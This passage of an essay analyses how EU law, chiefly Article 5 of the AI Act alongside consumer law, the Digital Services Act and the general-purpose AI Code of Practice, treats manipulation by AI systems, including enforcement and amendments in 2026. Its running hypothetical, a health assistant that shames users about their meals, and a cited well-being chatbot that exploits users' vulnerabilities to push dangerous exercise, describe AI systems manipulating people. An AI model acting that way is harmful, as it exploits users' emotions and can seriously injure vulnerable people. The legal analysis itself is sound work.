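
The Commission considers persuasion lawful if it is transparent, gives people relevant and accurate information, and lets them judge it for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and neither is a recommendation based on preferences that the user can see and change. But a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulative.

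Consent can also matter. The Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if users understood and freely agreed to this. The same reasoning would probably permit the health assistant's optional "strict coach" setting if the company explained it honestly.

The Commission's account is less convincing when it uses who benefits to tell manipulation from persuasion. It says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion benefits both. But a shop can give honest reasons purely to make a sale, and a health app can manipulate people for their own good, so the method of influence is a better guide.

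### The shaming health assistant under Article 5

Suppose the company behind the health assistant sells it in the EU, and the assistant regularly tells users to be ashamed of their meals.

The technique is probably manipulative, since it exploits people's shame and gives them no relevant information. The company could not defend itself just by showing that no employee wrote the messages. It is less certain that the messages materially distort behaviour. One reproach may only annoy the user, but months of reproaches, timed for moments when she tends to give in, could lead her to cancel meals she would otherwise have ordered.

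For most users, the ban would not apply, because skipping a takeaway and feeling bad for an evening is not significant harm, and their diet may improve. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers the temporary stress unavoidable and less important than the long-term benefit to their health.

Suppose a user has an eating disorder and the messages lead her to stop eating. The harm is serious, and a company that comments on people's meals should have foreseen it. The Commission discusses a similar case, in which a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise without rest or water. It concludes that the ban applies if the provider took no appropriate precautions, even if the provider didn't intend the harm. If the user's disorder is a long-term impairment,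 it might also count as a disability under Article 5(1)(b).

The same sentence can therefore be lawful for one user and part of a prohibited practice for another. Any large group of users will include people with eating disorders, so the company cannot safely assess only how the messages affect its typical customer. It could screen users for risk, but that would require sensitive health data, so removing the shaming messages for everyone would be simpler.

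### Consumer law and the Digital Services Act

Consumer law covers some of the milder cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission points out that the directive does not require significant harm. If the health assistant shamed people into buying the company's diet plan, consumer law would be a more promising basis for a case than Article 5.

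However, the directive protects people only as consumers, so it would not cover a chatbot that manipulated someone's vote, though Article 5 could if the harm were significant. Product safety law may help in other cases, since it requires consumer products, including those with built-in AI, to be safe for users' mental as well as physical health.

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its Article 25 prohibits platforms from using dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead or pressure users into actions they do not really intend. This rule is better suited to interfaces such as cancellation pages than to conversations. The Act defines an online platform as a service that publishes its users' content, so a chatbot that only replies to one person may fall outside the rule. Article 25 also does not apply to practices that consumer or data protection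 law already covers.

Both laws are therefore most useful against manipulation that serves a sale or takes place on a platform. Neither clearly covers a standalone assistant that shames people to improve their health.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those that companies use to build chatbots. Developers of the most advanced models must address several large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, according to EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

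The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories evaluate the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, add safeguards where necessary and report to the Commission.

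The Code focuses on the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, especially when it targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. It therefore gives developers little reason to test for everyday guilt trips, as does Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### Enforcement and amendments in late 2026

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the highest penalty in the Act. Three kinds of authority share the work, as EUbusiness explains:

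- **The AI Office**, which belongs to the Commission, handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large platforms or search engines.
- **National authorities** handle most other systems, which would include a health assistant that a small company built on somebody else's model.
- **The European Data Protection Supervisor** handles systems that EU institutions use.

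The ban became enforceable in August 2025, but about six months later no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The AI Office began its part of the enforcement on 2 August 2026 and now accepts complaints from the public.

Limited resources may hinder enforcement. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their central contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in a Chinese news report, 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

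The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as some recruitment tools, by 12 or 16 months. The amendments did not weaken any rule already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the ban on manipulation still stands. They also added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December. One covers AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

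A larger change to consumer law may follow. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The act would also add nearly twenty duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would ban dark patterns, including false claims that a product has almost sold out, and restrict addictive design. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of global turnover.

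Such fines would bring consumer law close to the AI Act in severity. It is less clear how much the proposal would do about chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would adequately protect people from AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and either could change the text.

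### The dispute over the harm threshold

The threshold leaves out process harm. The Commission says the ban is meant to protect autonomy and human dignity, yet undermining someone's autonomy is not enough to violate it. The clearest example is a chatbot that helps people quit smoking. It influences them through techniques they cannot perceive, but the Commission places it outside the ban because it benefits them. Someone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them will find this hard to accept.

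Small harms spread over many people are a second gap. Suppose a shopping assistant tricks two million people into paying €5 too much. Together they lose €10 million, but no one suffers significantly. The Commission counts the number of people affected as relevant, but says the effects on individuals must also be significant in each case. The Act's wording is more open, because Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". A lawyer could argue that the €10 million is a harm to the group, and the Court of Justice might agree.

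Defenders of the threshold can point to the size of the fines, which the Commission itself gives as a reason for authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Without a threshold, the ban might cover a pushy fitness app or a security course that sends staff fake scam emails for practice. Companies would face large fines over a concept that philosophers still have not agreed on how to define. It seems reasonable to reserve the heaviest penalty for the worst cases and leave the others to milder laws.

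This is a good argument for limiting the ban, but significant harm is not the only possible limit. The new ban on intimate images, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires only that the images were made without consent. Lawmakers cannot simply copy this approach for manipulation, which is much harder to check than consent. They could, however, prohibit a few recognisable tactics, with lower fines. Connecticut, for example, has prohibited guilt-tripping children at the end of a conversation.

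The defence also depends on other laws covering the milder cases. Consumer law should cover the €5 trick, but it offers much less protection against an app that manipulates people without selling them anything, so the law seems to leave a gap there.

### What the law leaves to designers

As general precautions, the Commission recommends that companies explain what a system can and cannot do, give users control over it, follow other relevant laws and keep up with good industry practice. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards before release and forbid manipulative uses in its terms, and companies that use the chatbot must not bypass those safeguards. These recommendations do not cover how to test for manipulation or how many failures are acceptable.

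Harmonised standards do not specify what the ban covers. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the matching legal rules. Under the AI Act, this presumption covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties for general-purpose models, but not Article 5. The standards for high-risk systems are also late. Parliament agreed to postpone parts of the Act so that the necessary standards would be in place, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A team could borrow risk management methods from the standards, but it would still have to decide what counts as manipulation.

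Article 5 suggests what to test. A development team could check replies to vulnerable users separately, test the system in long conversations, and compare users' decisions with those of people who used a neutral version of it. The team should also record which harms it foresaw and what it did about them, because an authority will probably ask.

A health assistant could pass all these checks and still shame most of its users. To prevent that, its designers would need a stricter rule than the law's, such as allowing emotional messages only when they draw attention to a reason the user has.
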